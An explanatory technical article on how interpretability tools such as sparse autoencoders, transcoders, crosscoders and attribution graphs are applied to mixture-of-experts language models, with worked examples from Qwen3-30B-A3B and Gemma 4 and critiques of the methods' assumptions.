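# Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs in mixture-of-experts language models

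## How expert routing works, and what the interpretability tools assume

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output, including which internal quantities represent which concepts and how earlier quantities produce later ones. Much of the work on language models relies on learned dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal state as a short list of components that a person can often recognise, such as "this is a Polish surname". A transcoder does the same for a whole layer's computation. An attribution graph links such components to show how the model got from a particular prompt to the next word.

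Researchers developed these tools on dense models, which use the same weights for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Many large language models are now mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which a layer holds a large pool of small networks and runs only a few of them for each token. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied the tools to MoE models and had to decide at each step how to handle the routing.

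Both kinds of model are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and then the feed-forward part, also called an MLP, works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The vectors a model computes during a run are called activations. The MoE design changes only the feed-forward part.

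### The mixture-of-experts layer

A dense feed-forward layer is a single network. An MoE layer has N smaller ones, the routed experts, and a router that selects k of them for each token. Write $x$ for the vector that enters the layer. In the simplest case the router holds one vector $w_i$ for each expert, and its score for expert $i$ is the dot product $r_i = w_i \cdot x$. A softmax turns the N router scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

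$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Call that set $T(x)$. Only these experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$, each multiplied by a gate weight $g_i(x)$:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Designers set the gate weight in one of two ways. Some use $p_i$ as it stands, so the selected weights sum to less than one, and to much less when the router spreads its probability over many experts. Others renormalise, dividing by the total of the selected experts:

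$$g_i(x) = \frac{p_i(x)}{\sum_{j \in T(x)} p_j(x)} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in T(x)} e^{r_j}}$$

After renormalisation, the gate weights always sum to one, and the scores of the unselected experts affect only which experts are selected. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the top eight experts hold 0.302 of the router probability in Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 0.182 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Dividing by those totals makes a typical gate weight about 3.3 times larger in Gemma and 5.5 times larger in Qwen.

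Some models add a shared expert, a network in the same layer that runs for every token whatever the router chooses. Its output is an extra term in the sum:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x) + E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

The idea of shared experts comes from a design called DeepSeekMoE. *OTCE* (2024), a paper on a later hybrid architecture, explains that shared experts are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

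Each expert is a small feed-forward network. One set of weights maps $x$ to a layer of hidden units, called the expert neurons. A nonlinear function acts on them, and a second set of weights maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

Two models recur in the experiments. One is Qwen3-30B-A3B, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It has 48 layers, with 128 experts per MoE layer, 8 active per token and no shared expert, unlike the team's previous MoE generation. "A3B" means that about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for a given token. MoE models are designed to reduce this active share. The Qwen Team found that its MoE base models performed about as well as its dense ones trained on the same data, with a fifth of the active parameters. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, write this model's layer as the plain weighted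 sum above, with renormalised gate weights.

According to Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 model card, Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 30 layers, 128 routed experts of which 8 are active, one shared expert, and 25.2 billion parameters of which 3.8 billion are active. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) reports that the model's residual stream is 2,816 numbers wide and each routed expert has 704 hidden units. The code that runs the model, Hugging Face's *modeling gemma4*, departs from the textbook equation in several places. The shared expert is an ordinary feed-forward network that runs beside the routed experts. The router, the routed experts and the shared expert all take the same residual vector as input, but each applies its own normalisation, which divides the vector by its overall size and rescales it. After renormalising, the router also multiplies each gate weight by a learned factor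 for that expert. This has little effect in practice, since *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that all 3,840 factors were 1.000 ± 0.011 after training.

What does matter is the last step. The layer normalises the routed sum and the shared output separately before adding them, an order that Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma4* confirms. Writing $R$ and $S$ for the two normalisations, the combined output is

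$$y = R\Big(\sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)\Big) + S\big(E_{\text{shared}}(x)\big)$$

with one more normalisation of the total before it joins the residual stream. Since $R$ divides the routed sum by its own size, any factor common to all eight gate weights cancels, and only their ratios count. It also means that an expert's contribution to the layer output depends on what the other seven produced, unless the analyst holds the divisor fixed.

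### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

Reading a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons or dimensions, so, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) puts it, the model must "smear" each concept over many neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for far more that overlap a little. The overlap does little harm if the concepts are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active at the same time. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one is active with strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, and a unit that sets negative values to zero removes the error. When two are active together with strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

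A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. It takes an activation $a$, computes how strongly each of a large number of features is present, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the feature's encoder vector, detects the feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector, is the direction it writes. The dictionary usually holds many times more features than $a$ has numbers. Training minimises

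$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the feature activations, pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade between the two. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the s largest entries of $z$, which fixes the number of active features directly. (The literature usually writes k for this number too, and calls the method "top-k". It has nothing to do with the k of the router.)

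A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. It reads the input $x$ of a feed-forward layer and has to predict the layer's output $y$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

An SAE describes what is in an activation, whereas a transcoder describes what a layer does, and can therefore stand in for it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the reason this is worth having. Suppose a feature after a feed-forward layer responds to surnames, and one wants to know which earlier features drive it. With SAEs on either side, the answer has to go through the layer's own neurons, whose response depends on the input, so a connection found on one sentence may not hold on the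 next. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is a product of two factors:

$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of the earlier feature and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of the later one. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed by the trained weights and can be informative by itself. For example, for one feature in GPT-2 small, the vocabulary entries whose embeddings best matched the encoder vector included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

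On dense models, transcoder features are about as readable as SAE features, or more so. Dunefsky and Chlenski's team judged 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) automated the comparison. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and another used the explanation to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. For dictionaries of 32,768 features with 32 active, trained on Pythia-160M, accuracy was 70.2% for SAEs and 78.7% for transcoders. Replacing the layer with the transcoder raised the model's prediction error by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE's 1.10%. A skip transcoder, which adds a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the transcoder's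 output, raised the error by only 0.73% and reached 80.9% accuracy.

### Patching and its gradient shortcut

A feature that looks meaningful may still play no part in the model's answer. Activation patching tests whether it does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus that of the other. A sweep repeats the experiment for every layer and position of interest. Copying activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one shows what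 is sufficient to restore an answer, while copying from the corrupted prompt into the working one shows what is necessary to keep it. If two components are both needed, restoring either one alone does nothing, so a sweep that restores one component at a time will miss them both.

Every patch costs a run of the model, which is too slow for thousands of features. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from a gradient. If $m$ is the measure of the output, $a$ the activation in the run one would patch, and $a'$ its proposed replacement, then

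$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial m / \partial a$ is the rate at which the output measure changes with each number in $a$. One backward pass computes it for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass replace the whole sweep. The estimate extrapolates linearly from the current state. It is accurate when the replacement is close to the original or the network responds almost linearly between them, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

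### Attribution graphs on a dense model

An attribution graph combines the dictionary with the gradient. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, built theirs in three steps.

They began by training transcoders to replace every feed-forward layer. Theirs is a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $z^{\ell'}$ for the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

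$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

The training loss is the squared error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty. Ordinary one-layer transcoders also work, but cross-layer transcoders give shorter graphs because a feature that would otherwise be repeated across several layers appears once. When the cross-layer transcoder with the largest dictionary replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer research model, the model's top next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, after the team had removed the easy ones.

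That gap is why the second step works on one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues add back, at every layer and position, the exact difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoders' prediction for that prompt. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws from each other position) and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. Attention and normalisation are then linear, and the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature switches on. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt.

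Now the graph can be read off. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the input tokens, the output logits, and the error nodes, which stand for the differences added back. An edge from feature $u$ to feature $v$ has the weight

$$A_{u \to v} = z_u\, w_{u \to v}$$

where $z_u$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{u \to v}$ adds up all the linear routes from its decoder vectors to the later feature's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Before the threshold, a feature's value is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, since nobody knows what produced them, so a graph in which they carry much of the weight explains little.

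In the team's worked example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph runs from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying each word's first letter, to the output. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

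A graph accounts for the information an attention head carried from one position to another, but not for why the head attended there, because the attention pattern is frozen. A graph can also agree exactly with the model on one prompt without having found the model's own mechanism, since two different functions can give the same output for the same input. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the activations of individual features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as expected from the graph. With some exceptions, they generally changed in the expected direction, though not always by the expected amount.

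### Three assumptions that routing breaks

These methods assume that a layer has one activation space, that it applies the same weights to every token, and that a small change inside the model has a small effect.

The feed-forward layer in a dense model has one input and one output, so it is clear where a dictionary should go. An MoE layer has the output of each expert, the weighted sum of those outputs, and, in Gemma 4, a shared output alongside that sum. Researchers can train one dictionary on the total or a separate one for each expert, and the two approaches may find different features.

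A transcoder builds in the assumption about weights by applying one encoder and one decoder to every token. An MoE layer is still a function from $x$ to $y$, so one can train a transcoder on it. But there are about 1.4 trillion ways to pick 8 experts from 128, and two tokens may have no routed expert in common. A feature that looks like one mechanism may therefore summarize several, each stored in different weights.

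Attribution patching and the perturbation tests depend on smoothness. Router scores change smoothly with the layer's input, but the set of selected experts changes abruptly. If the router selects eight experts and the ninth-ranked expert overtakes the eighth, one network stops running and another starts. An expert switch is a change in the selected set caused by a change earlier in the network. An ordinary gradient treats the selected set as constant, so it doesn't account for switches. An attribution graph also omits them if it freezes the router as it freezes attention patterns.

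## One dictionary for the whole layer: Qwen3-30B-A3B

The simplest way to train a sparse autoencoder on an MoE model is to ignore the routing and use a vector that exists for every token, whichever experts ran. One such vector is the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) includes residual-stream SAEs for all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with up to 131,072 features each. But the residual stream contains everything that attention and the earlier layers have added, so a feature found there is hard to trace to the experts of one layer.

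Zhuo and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the output of the MoE layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that output is just the weighted sum of eight expert outputs, so they could train a dictionary for the whole layer first and then work out how much each expert contributes to each feature.

They trained separate SAEs on layers 4, 30 and 46. Each SAE has $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) features for an output of 2,048 numbers. They lowered s, the number of active features per token, from 1,000 to 100 over the first 10,000 training steps. Each SAE was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens from the training corpus of Olmo 3, an open model. Five eighths of the tokens came from pretraining text, a quarter from step-by-step reasoning and an eighth from instruction-following examples. They computed the statistics on another 1.5 billion tokens of the same mixture.

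### Splitting a feature among the experts

Take a feature $f$ with encoder vector $e_f$ and bias $b_f$. Before the SAE decides which features to keep, it computes a number for each one, the pre-activation:

$$a_f = e_f \cdot y + b_f$$

The layer output $y$ is $\sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. So

$$a_f = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,\big(e_f \cdot E_i(x)\big) + b_f$$

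Each selected expert contributes one term, its gate weight times the projection of its output onto the encoder vector. These terms and a separate bias term add up exactly to $a_f$, which is the feature's activation if the feature is among the 100 that the SAE keeps for that token.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a router selects three experts with gate weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their outputs project onto the encoder vector as 4, 1 and −2. The bias is −0.5. The three terms are 2.0, 0.3 and −0.4, and the activation is

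$$2.0 + 0.3 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.4$$

Zhuo and colleagues set negative terms to zero before they compute shares. The positive terms total 2.3, so the first expert has a share of 87%, the second 13% and the third zero. Zhuo and colleagues drop negative terms because an expert with a large negative term usually keeps the feature off, and the statistics only include features that are on. The negative terms that do appear are a biased sample, because they were too weak to keep the feature off.

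In symbols, the share of expert $i$ in feature $f$ on one token is

$$C_{i,f}(x) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; g_i(x)\, e_f \cdot E_i(x)\big)}{\sum_{j \in T(x)} \max\big(0,\; g_j(x)\, e_f \cdot E_j(x)\big)}$$

The contribution fraction of an expert to a feature is the average of this share over all tokens on which the feature is active. The average weights these tokens equally, however strongly the feature activates, and counts the share as zero where the router did not select the expert. The paper averages over the whole corpus and then rescales each feature's 128 fractions to sum to one, which gives the same result. An expert that runs on half of a feature's tokens and supplies 60% each time has a fraction of 0.3.

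An expert dominates a feature if its contribution fraction is at least 0.2. Each fraction would be about 0.008 if all 128 experts contributed equally, and 0.125 if the same eight experts always ran and contributed equally. The threshold is therefore demanding, but "dominates" is still a strong word for an expert that may supply only a fifth of a feature's positive input. Up to five experts could dominate the same feature. The dominance graph connects each expert to the features it dominates, and those features are the expert's dominant set.

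### Few experts per feature, little overlap between experts

On a single token, a feature usually gets most of its input from one expert. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the eight gate weights on each token from largest to smallest, did the same with the eight experts' shares of each active feature's input, and averaged by rank. At layer 30, the top three gate weights average 0.231, 0.169 and 0.137, and the smallest averages 0.074. The top three shares average 0.512, 0.185 and 0.115, and the smallest averages 0.005. Layers 4 and 46 have the same pattern.

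The dominance graph tests whether the leading expert is the same from token to token. For most features it is.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the layer output that the SAE misses | 12.6% | 25.1% | 7.6% |
| Features with exactly one dominant expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Features with one or two dominant experts | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Features with no dominant expert | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
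| Negative terms dropped, out of 8 | 2.09 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| Expert pairs that share no dominated feature | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Median Jaccard similarity of two dominant sets | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.00014 |

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members across both. A median of about $10^{-4}$ means that two experts typically share almost none of their features. Every expert has a dominant set. The smallest, at layer 46, contains 83 features. On average, about half the features in a set have no other dominant expert.

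The near-disjointness largely follows from how few dominant experts each feature has. A feature with one dominant expert adds nothing to any overlap, and a feature with two adds to the overlap of only one of the 8,128 expert pairs. Given the layer 30 percentages, spreading the overlaps evenly over all pairs would produce a Jaccard similarity of about 0.002, close to the measured mean of 0.0016. The low median also shows that the overlap is very uneven. At layer 30, the 10% of pairs with the highest similarity account for 78.5% of all shared features, and only 20 pairs exceed 0.05. Those 20 pairs involve 34 experts, 28 of which appear in only one pair.

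### Java, geometry and Star Wars

To find out what the experts' features are about, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 features from each dominant set at layer 30. GPT-5.5 wrote a few words explaining each feature, based on five of its strongest contexts, five random ones, and the vocabulary entries that its decoder vector most raises or lowers. The team included random contexts because the strongest ones tend to look alike and lead to over-literal explanations. They made a word cloud from each expert's explanations. GPT-5.5 then labeled each cloud and sorted the 128 labels into groups.

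It returned eleven groups. Computing has 28 experts, text form 21, mathematics and reasoning 20, and applied science 18. Text form includes punctuation, document structure and garbled characters. Together, text form, language, and names and identifiers account for 36 experts that a list of academic subjects would have spread across different subjects. Art appears in one of the 128 labels.

Within a group, the experts have narrower roles. Expert 50 handles Java and Android, with features for Java import statements and database keys, while expert 57 handles front-end web code. Expert 1 handles geometry, and expert 76 handles arithmetic and polynomials. GPT-5.5 judged whether each explanation fitted its expert's theme. It found that 86.7% of expert 50's explanations fitted the theme, compared with 1.9% of explanations sampled from the other experts. Of the four experts the team tested, expert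 76 had the weakest fit, at 59.1% compared with 6.7%.

This gives more detail than the older method of looking at which tokens the router sends to an expert. The tokens sent to expert 72 are mostly words like "the", "and" and "of", but one of its features is active only on the "<=" sign in a binary search. Counting tokens would show that the expert received a "<=", but not that the sign was part of a binary search.

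Some experts in these groups combine unrelated themes. The full label of expert 72 is "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". Expert 111 covers competitive programming and Star Wars, and expert 65 combines the Bible, fiction franchises and the coordinates of vector graphics. The grouping prompt told GPT-5.5 to put every expert in one group, based on the theme that made up most of its label, so both 72 and 111 count as computing. Researchers disagree about whether an expert with two unrelated themes has a specialism at all. *RouterInterp*, a paper on explaining routing decisions, argues that a union of unrelated fine-grained features is normal for an expert.

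Experts that share features also tend to belong to the same group. Of the 20 pairs with an overlap above 0.05, 19 are in the same group, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. The exception is an expert for algebraic notation in LaTeX paired with one for chemical notation. This comparison is slightly circular, because the labels come from the same feature sets as the overlaps. But in those 20 pairs the shared features make up a median of 12.3% of either set, so the labels mostly reflect features the two experts don't share.

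The size of the groups is harder to interpret. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics have many experts because they made up much of Qwen3's training data, but they call this a conjecture because the Qwen Team has not published the proportions. The sizes also depend on the corpus they trained the SAE on. A quarter of it is step-by-step reasoning, and an SAE learns more features for kinds of text that are more common in its training data.

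### How much of the concentration comes from the method

Dropping the negative terms must make the shares steeper, since fewer experts then divide the total. The paper's response is that only 1.29 of the eight terms at layer 30 are negative on average. If the other 6.71 experts contributed equally, each would have a share of about 15%, well below 51%. This is a good but partial answer, because it leaves out how large the dropped terms were. In the example above, the top expert's share is 87% with the negative term dropped and 74% if the shares use absolute values instead. Reporting both versions would settle this, but the method still couldn't identify an expert that mainly keeps features off.

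Sorting also contributes, because any eight unequal numbers look steep once sorted. The paper's only baseline is the gate weights, which are unusually even. If a stick is broken at seven random points, the longest piece averages 34% of the length. The observed 51% is still clearly higher, but 34% is a fairer comparison than the gate weights' 23%. The SAE's selection step may also contribute, because it keeps the 100 highest totals out of a million, and one very large term can easily produce a high total. A better baseline would project the same expert outputs onto random directions and keep the highest totals in the same way.

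The dominance graph avoids the sorting problem because it averages by expert rather than by rank. If a different expert ranked first on each token, the averages would even out and few features would have a dominant expert.

But the graph may depend on the size of the dictionary. With a million features, many will be as narrow as the "<=" in a binary search. The router gets nearly the same input each time such a feature is active, so it selects nearly the same experts, and a stable leader is not very surprising. If several experts serve one concept, the dictionary could also split that concept into a feature for each expert. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features can split, but they trained dictionaries of only one size. A smaller dictionary with broader features would help to distinguish these possibilities.

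The number of hidden units in each expert could also contribute to this concentration. Bistras and Johnson, who train a separate dictionary for each expert, point out that an expert's output can span at most as many dimensions as the expert has hidden units. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists 768 hidden units per expert for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose layer output has 2,048 dimensions, so each expert's output can span at most three eighths of them. Some features may be concentrated in one expert simply because the others can't write much in those directions. Nobody has measured how much of the concentration this explains.

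The SAE misses more of the output at layer 30, where all the labels come from, than at the other two layers. Layer 30 also has the most features without a dominant expert, though three layers are too few to establish a pattern. The missing quarter of its output might well contain computation that many experts share, in which case the dominance graph would make the layer look more divided between experts than it is.

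Even a perfect split would describe only the run that produced it. In the worked example, the split implies that removing the third expert would raise the activation by 0.4, from 1.4 to 1.8. But Qwen3's router renormalises its gate weights, so the other two experts' weights would rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and the activation would be 2.375. If the router could still choose three experts, a new one would replace the third and add its own term. Zhuo and colleagues ran no interventions, but they propose a testable hypothesis that removing or editing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates. Until someone tests that, a dominant set shows only where features got their input, not what the model would lose without the expert.

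The results also come from one finished model, and the same analysis on an earlier checkpoint might give different ones. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* uses SAE features to build a different index of specialisation, and finds that this index does not rise steadily over training.

### Shared experts and normalised sums

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a convenient model for this method because it has no shared expert and doesn't normalise the sum. A shared expert adds one more term:

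$$a_f = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,\big(e_f \cdot E_i(x)\big) + e_f \cdot E_{\text{shared}}(x) + b_f$$

The split is still exact, but the contribution fraction is harder to compare between experts. The shared expert can contribute on every token, while a routed expert has a fraction of zero whenever the router does not select it. If the shared expert supplied half of a feature's positive input on average, at most two routed experts could reach the 0.2 threshold, however specialised they were. An analyst could compute fractions among the routed experts alone, but those would describe only part of the feature.

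Normalisation causes a different problem. For Gemma 4, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) specifies RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Write $v = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$ for the routed sum and $n$ for its width. Following the formula in Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, the normalised sum is

$$R(v) = \frac{\theta \odot v}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{n} + \varepsilon}$$

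where $\theta$ is a learned scale for each entry, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a dictionary that reads this vector, the term for expert $i$ is

$$\frac{g_i(x)}{\rho}\; e_f \cdot \big(\theta \odot E_i(x)\big)$$

These terms add up correctly as long as $\rho$ keeps its value from the original run, but $\rho$ depends on all eight experts. For example, if two weighted expert outputs are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5. Normalising the sum to length 1 scales the two parts to lengths 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the second expert then increases the first part from 0.6 to 1.0, although the first expert's own output hasn't changed. Gemma 4 has two other normalisations, so a dictionary on the final output needs three divisors held fixed. Training the dictionary on the routed sum before normalisation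 avoids this problem but leaves out the shared expert.

### Comparing an MoE model with a dense one

A single dictionary can also cover two models at once. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one list of feature activations and a separate decoder vector for each model, so that the same features have to reconstruct both:

$$\hat y^{\,m} = \sum_f z_f\, d_f^{\,m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{MoE}, \text{dense}\}$$

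In a crosscoder trained on two models, a feature that only one model uses should have a long decoder vector for that model and a short one for the other. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used this in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* to study whether routing changes what a model represents. They trained a dense model and an MoE model from scratch, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. The training data was about a billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories. They trained the crosscoder on the third layer's output from both models.

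To sort the features, they compared the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_f^{\,\text{dense}} \rVert - \lVert d_f^{\,\text{MoE}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_f^{\,\text{dense}} \rVert,\ \lVert d_f^{\,\text{MoE}} \rVert\big)} + 1\right)$$

Values below 0.3 count as MoE-only, values above 0.7 as dense-only, and the rest as shared. The "only" labels are loose, because a feature counts as MoE-only whenever its dense vector is less than 60% as long as its MoE vector.

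The first attempt used a standard crosscoder, which wrongly classed many features as shared although their two decoder vectors were almost at right angles (cosine similarity near zero). The measure $\Delta_f$ can't detect this mismatch because it depends only on the vectors' lengths. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the standard training objective overestimates what two very different models have in common.

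To fix this, the team designated some features as shared from the start. Each shared feature has one decoder vector for both models and a lighter sparsity penalty, which encourages it to capture what the models have in common. Earlier work comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself had set this penalty to between 0.1 and 0.2 of the ordinary one, but those values gave poor reconstructions here, and the team needed a ratio of about 0.7. The final version, which also kept only the largest activations across each batch, explained about 87% of the variance and yielded 18,940 shared features, 3,226 dense-only features and 910 MoE-only features.

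The remedy only partly worked. The reserved features have a cosine similarity near one because the two models use the same decoder vector for them. Many of the other features in the shared range still have low similarities, and some have decoder vectors that point in opposite directions. The values of $\Delta_f$ also don't form the three clear clusters that appear when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, so the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7 don't mark natural boundaries.

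A cosine near zero doesn't prove that a feature is falsely shared, either. Two models trained from scratch have no common set of axes, so they could represent the same concept in unrelated directions. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) build this into a toy model where the true concepts are known. They pass the second model's concept vectors through a random linear map and a shift, so that even a shared concept points in different directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues tied the decoder vectors, which assumes that the two models' axes match, but separate training gives no reason to expect this.

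Jiralerspong and Bricken test features by their effects in two real dense models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate a feature's decoder vector. They then add the original vector to the first model's activations and the translated vector to the second's, and a language model judges whether both models' behaviour changes in the same way. A similar test on the small MoE and dense models would show which of the 18,940 features counted as shared have the same effect in both.

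The difference between 910 and 3,226 exclusive features is also hard to interpret without such a test. In the toy model, crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, so the number of exclusive features partly depends on training length and dictionary size. This bias should affect both models, so it doesn't by itself explain why the dense model has three and a half times as many. But each exclusive feature misclassified as shared lowers one model's count, and it isn't known how these errors are divided between the two models.

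In Chaudhari and colleagues' data, the MoE-only features are active on more tokens than the shared ones, and the dense-only features on fewer. This fits poorly with their interpretation that the MoE model has more specialised features and the dense model broader ones, because a specialised feature would normally be active less often. They left the question of what the features respond to for future work.

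## One dictionary for each expert: Gemma 4

A dictionary trained on the summed output of an MoE layer mixes the experts' contributions, so the analyst has to work out afterwards which expert supplied what. The alternative is to give each expert its own dictionary, which is used only when that expert runs. Bistras and Johnson tried this at the fifteenth of Gemma 4 26B-A4B's 30 layers, with a design they call NR-SAE. They wanted to know whether a dictionary does better if it reuses the sparse choice the router has already made for each token.

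A preliminary test on the same model gives some reason to think it would. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that giving the selected experts equal gate weights raises perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 34%, while running randomly selected experts instead raises it by 2,436%. The choice of experts therefore affects Gemma 4's predictions far more than their exact weights do.

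### How the per-expert design works

Each of the 128 routed experts gets a small dictionary, or bank, of 512 features. For each token, the model's own router, whose weights stay frozen, selects eight experts. Only those experts' banks are used, and each keeps its four largest feature activations. So 8 × 512 = 4,096 of the 128 × 512 = 65,536 stored features are available for each token, and at most 8 × 4 = 32 are active. The number is lower when ReLU leaves a bank with fewer than four positive values.

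Leaving out a constant that centres the data, the bank of expert $i$ computes

$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{Top}_4\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}\,u + b^{(i)}\big)\Big), \qquad \hat E_i(x) = W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}\, z^{(i)}$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_4$ sets all but the four largest entries to zero. The design has two versions, which differ only in the input $u$. In the SAE, $u$ is the expert's output $E_i(x)$, and the bank has to rebuild it. In the transcoder, $u$ is the vector $x$ that all the routed experts receive, and the bank has to predict what expert $i$ will make of it.

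Bistras and Johnson take each expert's output before the layer weights the eight outputs, adds them and normalises the sum. A bank's target therefore doesn't depend on the other seven experts' outputs, as it would after Gemma 4's normalisation, which divides all eight by a shared number. The shared expert has no bank. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* lists 2,112 hidden units for it, three times as many as a routed expert has. The dictionary therefore leaves out a sizeable part of the layer.

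The gate weights enter only through the training loss, which is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum \big\lVert g_i(x)\,\big(E_i(x) - \hat E_i(x)\big) \big\rVert^2}{\sum \big\lVert g_i(x)\,\big(E_i(x) - \bar E\big) \big\rVert^2}$$

Both sums run over all tokens in a batch and the eight selected experts for each token. $\bar E$ is the average expert output, the same for every bank. Because the gate weight is squared, an error in an expert with gate weight 0.3 counts nine times as much as an equal error in an expert with gate weight 0.1. Always predicting $\bar E$ gives a loss of 1. Explained variance is 1 minus the same ratio computed on evaluation text, so it is 0 for that constant prediction and 1 for a perfect prediction.

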